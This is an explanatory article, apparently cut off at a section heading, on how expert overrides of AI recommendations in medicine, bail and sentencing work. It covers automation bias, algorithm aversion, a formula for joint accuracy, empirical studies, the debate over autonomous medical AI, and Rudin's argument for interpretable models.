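# Expert override of AI in safety-critical decisions: how to design and test it, and what interpretability and accuracy have to do with it

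## What an expert override is

An expert override is a decision by an authorised person that replaces, stops or reverses what an AI system recommended or did. The expert is someone qualified in the field of the decision, such as a physician, pilot, judge or plant operator, rather than an engineer who built the system. Hospitals, courts, airlines and power companies keep an expert in place because they expect someone with years of training to notice at least some of the AI system's errors. How useful this safeguard is depends on how often experts notice those errors and whether a model they can understand helps them do so.

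Override is narrower than human oversight, the term that regulators use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when something looks wrong, with interventions that range from correcting one output to retraining the whole model. Developers who watch for a slow loss of accuracy over months are doing oversight, and so is a compliance officer who reads patient complaints. An override concerns a single case, usually while there is still time to prevent harm, and an expert override is made by a domain expert. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures.

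### A disagreement over a lung scan

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*, watched radiologists use AI tools in a hospital they call Urbanside. One of them, Dr. T, was searching a chest CT scan for nodules, small spots in the lung that are sometimes cancer. Nodules are hard to pick out because they appear as small white circles, and one scan may contain hundreds of similar circles that are normal tissue or bone. Dr. T first read the scan alone, then opened the AI tool's results, which marked three spots he had not flagged. He re-examined each spot on the images, overruled one mark and added the other two to his findings. A colleague, Dr. F, rejected two marks on another scan because he recognised them as bits of bone protruding from the chest.

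Each mark is an output of the model, and rejecting one is an override. An unmarked spot is also an output, because the model has in effect classed it as normal. The tool regularly left out nodules that the radiologists had found, and a radiologist who reports such a nodule has overridden the tool just as Dr. F did.

We cannot tell from Dr. T's decision alone whether he was right. It can take years to find out whether a small spot is benign. Another radiologist at Urbanside felt sure that a three-millimetre nodule was benign only because a scan from five years earlier showed it at the same size. An override can be correct or mistaken, so counting overrides does not measure their quality.

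When experts form their judgement also matters. Following regulatory guidelines, the hospital had its radiologists form their own judgement before looking at the tool's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, in which the interface or procedure makes the expert think before seeing the AI's answer, usually by having them record a judgement first.

A hospital might hope for augmentation, where the radiologist does better with the tool than alone, or synergy, where the pair also does better than the tool alone. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, explained in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* why synergy is at least possible. If a tool finds 95 percent of lung nodules and radiologists find 90 percent, the radiologist will still find some of the 5 percent that the tool missed, because people and machines make mistakes on different cases. The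 hospital gets that benefit only if the radiologist can also avoid overriding the tool when it is correct.

### Three ways to place the expert

In the first arrangement, an expert must approve the AI's output before it has any effect. In Dr. T's department, for example, the AI's marks had no effect until a radiologist wrote them into a report. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* describes this arrangement as a checkpoint at which experts review, validate or override a decision before it takes effect. It is usual in diagnostic medicine and criminal justice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of Durham Constabulary in England, which in 2017 introduced a tool that graded suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation.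 *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at selective universities, where admissions officers see a score beside each application and make the decision themselves. Power grids may also adopt it. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) presents a use case, developed with grid operators, in which an AI assistant recommends ways to relieve an overloaded line and an engineer chooses among them.

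Some tasks leave no time for approval, so in the second arrangement the system acts and the expert can stop or reverse it. Cars with automated driving work this way, with a driver who is supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System on the Boeing 737 MAX did too. This software moved the aircraft's stabiliser without the pilots' approval, and they had to counteract it when it wrongly pushed the nose down. Railways are exploring a slower version. Mussi and colleagues describe rescheduling software that detects a disruption, decides on new train movements and carries them out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority.

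The third arrangement is deferral, in which the system handles most cases and passes the rest to an expert. The Alan Turing Institute lists uncertainty thresholds, risk levels and sensitive contexts as possible triggers for the transfer. Social media moderation already works this way. Software flags a post as potentially harmful and a moderator judges it, often within seconds. In other sectors, deferral is mostly still a proposal. The EDPS argues that a system for welfare claims should hand over any claim that does not fit its criteria, such as one where income records conflict with the claimant's declared income. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* reports on a similar scheme for hospitals, in which AI might handle routine scans alone and radiologists would take the ambiguous or critical ones.

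In practice, the three differ in what happens when the expert does nothing. Under prior approval, the system takes no action, which is safe when a decision can wait but dangerous when a power line is overheating. When the system acts first, its action stands. Under deferral, the expert never sees the cases the system kept, so any error in them goes through unless someone audits them later. Confident mistakes are the worst kind here, because the system keeps the cases it is confident about.

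The field in which an AI system is used does not determine whether it recommends decisions or carries them out automatically. Air traffic supervisors divide airspace into sectors and redraw them as traffic changes, and the AI system planned for that job could either recommend a new division or implement it automatically. Some medical AI systems leave no room for an override. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images at the point of care.

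### Models an expert can and cannot follow

Dr. F could reject the two marks because he recognised that they were on bone. The tool did not show him why it had marked those spots. Whether it could have done so depends on the type of model.

An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can follow. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give an example that fits on four lines. Their program searched records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules to predict whether someone would reoffend within two years. In plain words, it found this:

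1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A judge can run any defendant through the list by hand. A 19-year-old man with no record gets a yes on the first line, and the judge can see that age and sex alone produced it. None of the four lines includes the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge who thinks it matters knows that the prediction doesn't already include it. Other interpretable forms include small decision trees and sums of one-variable curves, in which each fact about a patient adds or subtracts a readable number of points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretability depends on the domain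 and comes in degrees, from models a person can understand in full to models with only a light constraint on their form.

An opaque model, which Rudin and many others call a black box, is one that a person cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The Urbanside tool is too complex to follow. It is a neural network, which puts the brightness values of the scan through many layers of multiplications and additions, using numbers learned from a large set of past cases. An engineer could print out all those numbers and still be unable to tell Dr. T why the tool counted one white circle as a nodule but not its neighbour. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is opaque because its maker does not publish the formula, which takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness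 of the current crime, that judges are supposed to add it themselves, and that many of them may not know this. They could see such an omission at a glance in the four-line list.

A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. The common example in imaging is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the output. A heat map of Dr. F's scan might highlight the spot near the ribs. That would show which pixels mattered, but not whether the network had detected the texture of a nodule or only a bright round edge. In Rudin's example, the heat map of a dog photograph looks almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so it cannot explain why one label is right and the other wrong. A language model's written rationale is also a post hoc explanation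 if the model writes it after reaching its answer, and even a readable rationale may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

The distinction matters when an expert disagrees with the model. Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, described the radiologist's problem to Knowable Magazine as a question: is that really an abnormality, "or am I missing something"? The expert can look for the answer in an interpretable model's calculation, but with an opaque model has to go back to the scan and to any explanation the system supplies, which may not be faithful to the calculation.

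### Two opposite errors

Experts can err by deferring to a machine too easily or by refusing to defer. Automation bias is the tendency to defer too easily, accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. The idea comes from aviation. In the 1990s, as flight computers took over navigation and fault diagnosis, psychologists working with NASA began to study how this affected flight crews. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied the tendency in pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer screens. They described automated cues as a shortcut that replaces careful looking.

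Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or although other instruments contradict it. On the lung scan, a radiologist who stops looking because the tool marked nothing, and so misses a nodule, makes an omission error. One who reports the end of a rib as a nodule because the tool circled it makes a commission error. Some writers on radiology use a separate term, automation complacency, for the drop in vigilance after long use of a reliable system, but a nodule missed for that reason is still an omission error under Skitka's definition. The concern has since spread well beyond aviation and medicine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre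 at Georgetown University, treats automation bias as a significant challenge for national security and military operations.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than human judgement, especially after seeing the machine err. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared expert predictions with simple statistical formulas, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. Many professionals still preferred their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this preference in *Algorithm Aversion*. In experiments where people could rely on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, they traced the preference partly to seeing the model err. Their example is a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and loses twenty minutes. Most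 drivers would shrug off that mistake, but many would stop trusting a navigation device that made it.

The same radiologist can show both automation bias and aversion in a single week. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and medical AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that a silly false alarm that no colleague would raise can lead physicians to dismiss the whole system, while long use can lead them to trust it too much. Whether a clinician agrees with the system is not enough to identify either tendency. Sánchez describes the healthy middle as calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms a view first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and checks any conflict between the two.

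### Three quantities

Three numbers are enough to describe how well an override works. The model's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are right. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the expert replaces with the right answer. The false-override rate is the share of the model's right outputs that the expert replaces with a wrong one. Together they determine joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right after the expert has accepted or overridden the model. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, and algorithm aversion raises the false-override rate.

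An override catches an error only if it replaces a wrong output with the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong output always does this. When there are many possible answers, a physician can be right to reject the model's diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one.

Kottler's rule of thumb shows why all three numbers are necessary. If a radiologist accepts the AI's result 99 times in 100 and the AI is only 95 percent accurate, her team talks to that radiologist. About five of those hundred outputs are wrong, and a radiologist who overrode once caught at most one of them. But overriding exactly five times doesn't show that a radiologist is catching the errors. If the five overrides were of the AI's five errors, every final answer is right. If they were of correct outputs, there are now ten errors, when the AI alone would have made five. Someone has to establish the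 true diagnoses to tell these cases apart, because the override log looks the same in both.

Telling an expert to be more sceptical does not solve this. Gaube and colleagues treat spotting AI errors as signal detection, a framework from the psychology of perception in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. An expert who acts on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs. To catch more errors without overturning more correct outputs, the expert needs better cues or more skill in reading them. Proponents of interpretable models are in effect promising better cues, such as the judge's discovery that the charge is missing from the list. An interpretable model is worth using only if experts catch more errors with it, and if those extra catches outnumber any additional errors the model makes.

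## Deciding whether the expert should have the last word

Organisations usually let an expert overrule an AI system for one of four reasons: the expert may know facts missing from the model's data, conditions may have changed since the developers trained the model, the decision may involve a choice between values, or someone may have to answer for the result. The first two reasons are claims about accuracy, which a test can confirm or refute. The other two can justify keeping the expert even when the model is right more often.

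### Reasons to keep the expert

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who found that simple formulas usually beat expert predictions, also gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday night, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they were rare in its data, so anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it.

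The example works because the broken leg is easy to verify, nearly settles the question and is missing from the formula. Experts also meet many facts that the formula leaves out but that settle very little. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who received a risk score with a short report on each defendant. The report gave the defendant's address and sometimes a pretrial officer's note about mental illness or a threat to a witness, none of which went into the score. Only some of these facts help predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, similarly distinguish case-specific information that a tool lacks, such as a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the judge's own fatigue. But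 a judge acting on noise may feel just as sure of having spotted a broken leg. A judge who cannot see which facts a secret formula such as COMPAS includes may also double-count a fact by adjusting for something already in the score.

One argument for giving experts the last word is that models learn from past cases, and conditions change. The city in the bail study updated its risk tool several times to keep up with its current defendants, and stopped using it in early 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews. An expert may notice such a change before anyone has the data to retrain a model. But experts learn from past cases too, and if a change affects every case, that is a reason to withdraw or retrain the model, since having experts correct its outputs one at a time is only a temporary fix.

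Some disagreements between an expert and an AI are about values, and more data would not settle them. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep low scorers out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. The judges had not necessarily misjudged the risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable, and the risk score does not measure culpability.

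Treatment decisions in medicine are similar. A model that recommends whatever gives the longest average survival will be wrong for a patient who would trade some months of life for more time at home. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026 that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that a clinician must then answer for the choice (as reported in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026).

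### When overriding raises accuracy

The claims about accuracy come down to arithmetic. Take a decision with two options, such as release or detain. Call the model's accuracy a, the catch rate c and the false-override rate f. The model gets a share a of the cases right and the remaining 1 − a wrong. The expert turns a fraction c of the wrong answers into right ones, which adds c(1 − a). The expert also turns a fraction f of the right answers into wrong ones, which takes away f·a. So:

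joint accuracy = a + c(1 − a) − f·a

Suppose the expert catches half of the model's errors and overturns 4 percent of its right answers. Over 1,000 cases, the same expert has opposite effects on two models:

| Model's accuracy (a) | Model's errors | Errors caught (c = 50%) | Right answers overturned (f = 4%) | Joint accuracy | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 36 | 91.4% | 5.6% |
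| 97% | 30 | 15 | 39 | 94.6% | 1.5% |

The expert is just as skilled and careful with the second model, but that model makes fewer errors for the expert to correct and gives more right answers that the expert could wrongly override.

The last column gives the false-override rate at which the expert makes no difference. At that point gains equal losses, so c(1 − a) = f·a, and therefore:

break-even f = c(1 − a)/a

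An expert who corrects half the errors of a 97 percent accurate model will still lower overall accuracy if they also overturn more than about one in 65 of its right answers. With a 99 percent accurate model, the limit is about one in 200. Few people are that restrained when they disagree with a machine, so the case for a general right of override weakens as models improve.

On a two-option question, the test is simply whether more than half of the overrides are right. With the 90 percent model, 50 of the expert's 86 overrides were right, but with the 97 percent model only 15 of 54 were. With more than two options, some overrides swap one wrong answer for another, which leaves accuracy unchanged, so only catches and false overrides count.

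If an expert always replaces the model's answer with their own, the final decisions are exactly as accurate as the expert. For example, if a physician is right 85 percent of the time and the model is right 90 percent of the time, overriding every answer would lower accuracy from 90 to 85 percent. To improve on a model that is more accurate overall, the physician has to recognize the cases where the model is more likely than they are to be wrong. Recognizing those cases is a different skill from diagnosis, and a good diagnostician may lack it.

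Both c and f depend on the model as well as the expert. A better model's remaining errors may be too subtle for the expert to see, which lowers the catch rate, or so odd that any professional would spot them. A hospital that buys a more accurate model therefore has to measure both rates again.

### When one error costs more than another

Joint accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan as one error each, but few patients would consider them equally bad. In the earlier example of the 97 percent model, the expert caught 15 errors and added 39, which lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Suppose the 15 were cancers that the model had missed and the 39 were harmless spots that the expert sent for follow-up. If a needless follow-up is one unit of harm and a missed cancer is ten, the expert prevented 150 units of harm and added 39, so the patients are better off despite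 the lower accuracy.

If the expert instead removed 15 false alarms but dismissed 39 real cancers, the override would prevent 15 units of harm and add 390.

To account for this, we can multiply the break-even rate by the harm of an error the expert removes, divided by the harm of an error the expert introduces. In the first case, the expert can overturn up to 15.5 percent of right answers before doing net harm, compared with 1.5 percent when all errors are equally harmful. In the second case, the limit drops to about 0.15 percent. A hospital could therefore reasonably let any radiologist add a finding to the tool's list but require a second opinion before removing one of the tool's marks.

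A person has to choose the ratio between the two kinds of error, because the model does not supply it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe strict judges as willing to jail more people who would not have reoffended in order to release fewer who would. Lenient judges make the opposite trade. Setting the cut-off for a "high risk" score involves the same choice. Two judges who agree on every defendant's risk can therefore override different recommendations without either being wrong about the facts.

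### What the experiments found

The broadest evidence on how often people improve on the AI in practice comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Those papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of this evidence is about override.

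They put all the results on one scale, Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation. But the combination did worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, there was no synergy, and an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

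The average covers two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy on different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the combination 69 percent. When the task was to classify images of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent and the combination 90 percent.

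By the formula, people in the bird task must have corrected at least 63 percent of the model's errors to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 percent, even if they never spoiled a right answer. In the hotel review task, they must have overturned at least 5 percent of its right answers, and more if they also corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it is consistent with these figures. When people are weak at a task and often override a good model, the combined accuracy will fall towards their own.

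These averages may not apply to a particular hospital or court. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the participants included doctors, students and people recruited online. On average, it made no significant difference whether participants were experts or whether they saw an explanation of the AI's answer (a later section discusses explanations). The experiments are also old for this field, since they used AI from 2023 or earlier.

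A further objection is that the experimenters gave too little attention to human learning. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025, revised August 2026) re-analyses all 74 papers and argues that this explains the poor average. Someone who never finds out which overrides were right has little chance to learn when the model fails. Research on predicting reoffending gives this some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that lay people did relatively well in one experiment where they learned at once whether each prediction was correct, and considerably worse in experiments without that feedback. They also regard such feedback as unrealistic, and for slow outcomes such as lung nodules they are right. A hospital that wants its experts to learn from their overrides would have to collect the outcomes and report them to those experts.

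Later work in medicine has mostly failed to find synergy, which is a weaker result than finding harm. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, is the closest medical counterpart to the 2024 meta-analysis. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the review found that teams of clinicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials of clinicians using language models and found that the combination did not always beat the model, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone,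 but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a large advantage for either.

Part of the problem may be that physicians give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, who described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 percent of them on a standard measure of how well a reader separates sick patients from healthy ones. Yet access to the AI did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. The AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident.

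Physicians still have useful knowledge to add. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than those from either group alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. But the researchers pooled these answers, and no physician decided whether to accept an AI's diagnosis. Letting one physician overrule the AI at will may be a poor way to use what physicians know.

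### Bail and sentencing

Courts provide evidence unavailable from experiments, because judges there decide real cases and are free to override a tool's recommendations. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode 18 percent of recommendations between 2016 and 2020. They detained, or set bail too high for, 12 percent of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and they released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

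It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because a court never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. A judge may also override because she prefers to release more people, rather than because she thinks the tool has misjudged the risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge's released defendants with the group the algorithm would have released at the same rate. If the judge's group had more missed court dates and new arrests, she was worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release, however lenient she was. The researchers estimated how detained defendants would have behaved from similar people released by more lenient judges, which was possible because the city assigned cases nearly at random.

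On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Of the 62 judges, 90 percent did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have used the facts outside the score differently. In a survey, they put more importance on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race, and their decisions gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The weaker judges' release rate also fell by as much as 12 percentage points after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on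 release, according to a graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The better judges showed no such drop.

Even with nearly 38,000 cases, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best tenth reliably, so a court could not reliably limit overrides to that group. It could more realistically teach all its judges which outside facts are worth acting on, or require them to name the fact behind an override.

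A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had quite different results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines hearings where a judge decides between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. The judge saw the recommendation of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases when the judge did not see it, and in 24.5 percent when the judge did. The tool had some influence, but the judge's decisions were no more accurate with it.

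No cases in the trial left the decision to the tool, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits on how well it could have done alone. For both missed court dates and new violent crime, the tool would have made significantly more errors than the judge, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. By the formula, its accuracy was low enough to make the judge's overrides worthwhile. A court that had read only the bail study from the other city might have taken away the judge's discretion to override the tool.

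Other comparisons are just as mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues of New York–style bail decisions, in which a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects in actual courts.

The Virginia study shows why an override should not automatically count as an error. Judges gave an alternative to jail or prison to fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for one. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and its influence seemed to fade over time. Some of the potential benefit was lost because judges were lenient towards young defendants. With the tool in use, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points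 if judges had followed every recommendation. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

Angelova and colleagues think it is unlikely that the weak bail judges were also pursuing other goals, because the law in that city told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar for defendants of different races, ages and charges. Sentencing judges are allowed to weigh punishment and culpability too, so the same departure from a score can be a mistake at a bail hearing but a legitimate decision at sentencing.

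### The dispute over autonomous medicine

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026) that physicians who stay in the loop to correct an AI's errors will probably make its performance worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030.

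They first argue that AI already equals or beats physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3, which the company has since superseded, ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex real cases, compared with 15.9 percent for 20 internists on a subset of 302. It also reports a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients under standard care.

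Next they argue that once AI is consistently better alone, adding a physician lowers performance. They base this on the reversal in the 2024 meta-analysis, the review of 52 clinical studies, and the tendency of highly trained people to distrust algorithms. They also expect physicians' skills to decline as they rely on AI. They cite chess as a precedent, saying that by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers.

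The first step has much more support than the second. Results like o3's compare physicians alone with AI alone, so they measure the accuracy of each but not how many errors a physician would catch or add when reviewing the AI. The 52-study review found no gain from combining the two, which is weaker than finding a loss. The strongest evidence for a loss is the −0.54 from the meta-analysis, but that figure averages across fields and mixes experts with lay people. Still, the arithmetic supports the essay. If the model keeps improving and physicians keep overriding it at close to their present rate, their corrections will eventually do net harm.

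The co-authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. According to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile reply in The Medical Republic, Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a good reason to look closely at the essay's choice of studies, but they do not make the studies wrong. The essay includes the caveats that most of its evidence comes from simulated encounters and that a few recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better, including on cases with atypical features.

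In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji raises a different objection to the evidence. Drawing on the history of efforts to improve hospital quality, he argues that improving a measurable step of care often fails to make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The objection is serious because most of the essay's studies measure steps such as history-taking and diagnosis. But the AI in the Kenyan trial advised clinicians, so the trial doesn't show how patients would have fared if the AI had decided alone. An advocate of autonomy might even suspect that clinicians ignored good advice. Ranji asks for a comparison of both kinds of care on real patients' outcomes, which would also answer the advocate.

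The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, defends their role on broader grounds. In a framework released with the Digital Medicine Society, it argues that individual tasks will change while the physician's responsibilities, including human connection and clinical judgement, stay largely the same. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. This argument is strongest as a point about scope. An AI that excels at five tasks may still be unable to look after a frightened person with chest pain, whose care involves deciding which task to do next and doing some of the work by hand. But this doesn't show that a physician should be free to overrule the AI on those five tasks.

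### Accuracy and accountability

Parsons and Rodman accept much of what the *JAMA* essay says about diagnosis. Their claim is that someone must own the decision that follows. A clinician who will have to answer for the result, they write, "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again will consider what happens to the relationship if things go badly. (Rodman has done unrelated work for Google; Parsons reports no financial interest.)

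This is a claim about what patients are owed, so no measurement of joint accuracy could refute it, and it can hold even for a model that is right 99 percent of the time. But it also gives no reason to expect fewer errors. A hospital that keeps physicians in charge for the sake of accountability should find out how many errors this adds. With the 97 percent model and the expert from the table, it adds 24 wrong decisions in every 1,000.

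But researchers can test one part of the claim, that people decide better when they have to answer for the result. Evidence from courts gives some reason for doubt. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who goes on to reoffend than for detaining someone who would not have. This pushes them towards detention whether or not it is right. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. She suggests that the recommendation partly shielded judges from blame if things went wrong. Being answerable does change decisions, but it pushes people towards the option that carries less blame. Medicine has little comparable evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often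 discuss accountability but rarely test it.

Accountability also does not require a physician to have the last word on every output. A hospital can answer for choosing the model, deciding which cases it handles and checking the results, much as it answers for a laboratory whose blood tests no physician repeats. This leaves open how the law would divide that responsibility. Parsons and Rodman could reply that a patient harmed by a bad decision deserves more than an institution's apology. That reply is persuasive for treatment decisions, but less so for deciding whether a spot is a nodule, which has a right answer regardless of what the patient wants.

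This suggests separating the part of a decision that depends on facts from the part that depends on preferences. If tests show that a model diagnoses better alone than with a physician reviewing it, the hospital can let the model's diagnosis stand unless the physician can point to a fact that the model did not have. The physician and patient would still choose the treatment. Turning down the model's highest-ranked option would not count as a false override, because the ranking does not include what the patient is willing to risk.

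Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. This condition is hard to meet under many existing arrangements. A physician who signs off hundreds of AI outputs a day without time to think about them formally has the last word, and would take the blame for errors that he or she had no real chance to catch.

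## Choosing between an interpretable and an opaque model

An organisation that keeps an expert in charge often has to choose between an interpretable model and an opaque one that scores slightly higher in tests. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for the interpretable model. She argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can follow instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. In her view, explanations of opaque models are bound to be inaccurate, and there is usually an interpretable model that performs about as well.

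### Why explanations fall short of the model

Suppose a hospital explains an opaque model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simple model matched the opaque one perfectly, the hospital could use the simple one alone. So if the hospital needs the opaque model, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the expert does not know which cases those are.

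An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly but give the wrong reasons for it. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a formula that uses race can produce similar scores to one that uses only age and criminal history. A judge who believed ProPublica's explanation might adjust black defendants' scores to correct for a dependence on race that COMPAS may not have.

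An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's illness. She accepts that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this. A developer checking a model before release may only need to see that it relies on the wrong part of the image, but a radiologist deciding whether to overrule one output needs the actual reasons for it.

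Complicated models also give people more chances to enter wrong data. If staff mistype 1 percent of the 130 or more factors in COMPAS, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. According to Rudin, COMPAS and the short rule list have similar rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders in Broward County, so the extra factors bring no visible benefit.

### Why a simple, accurate model often exists

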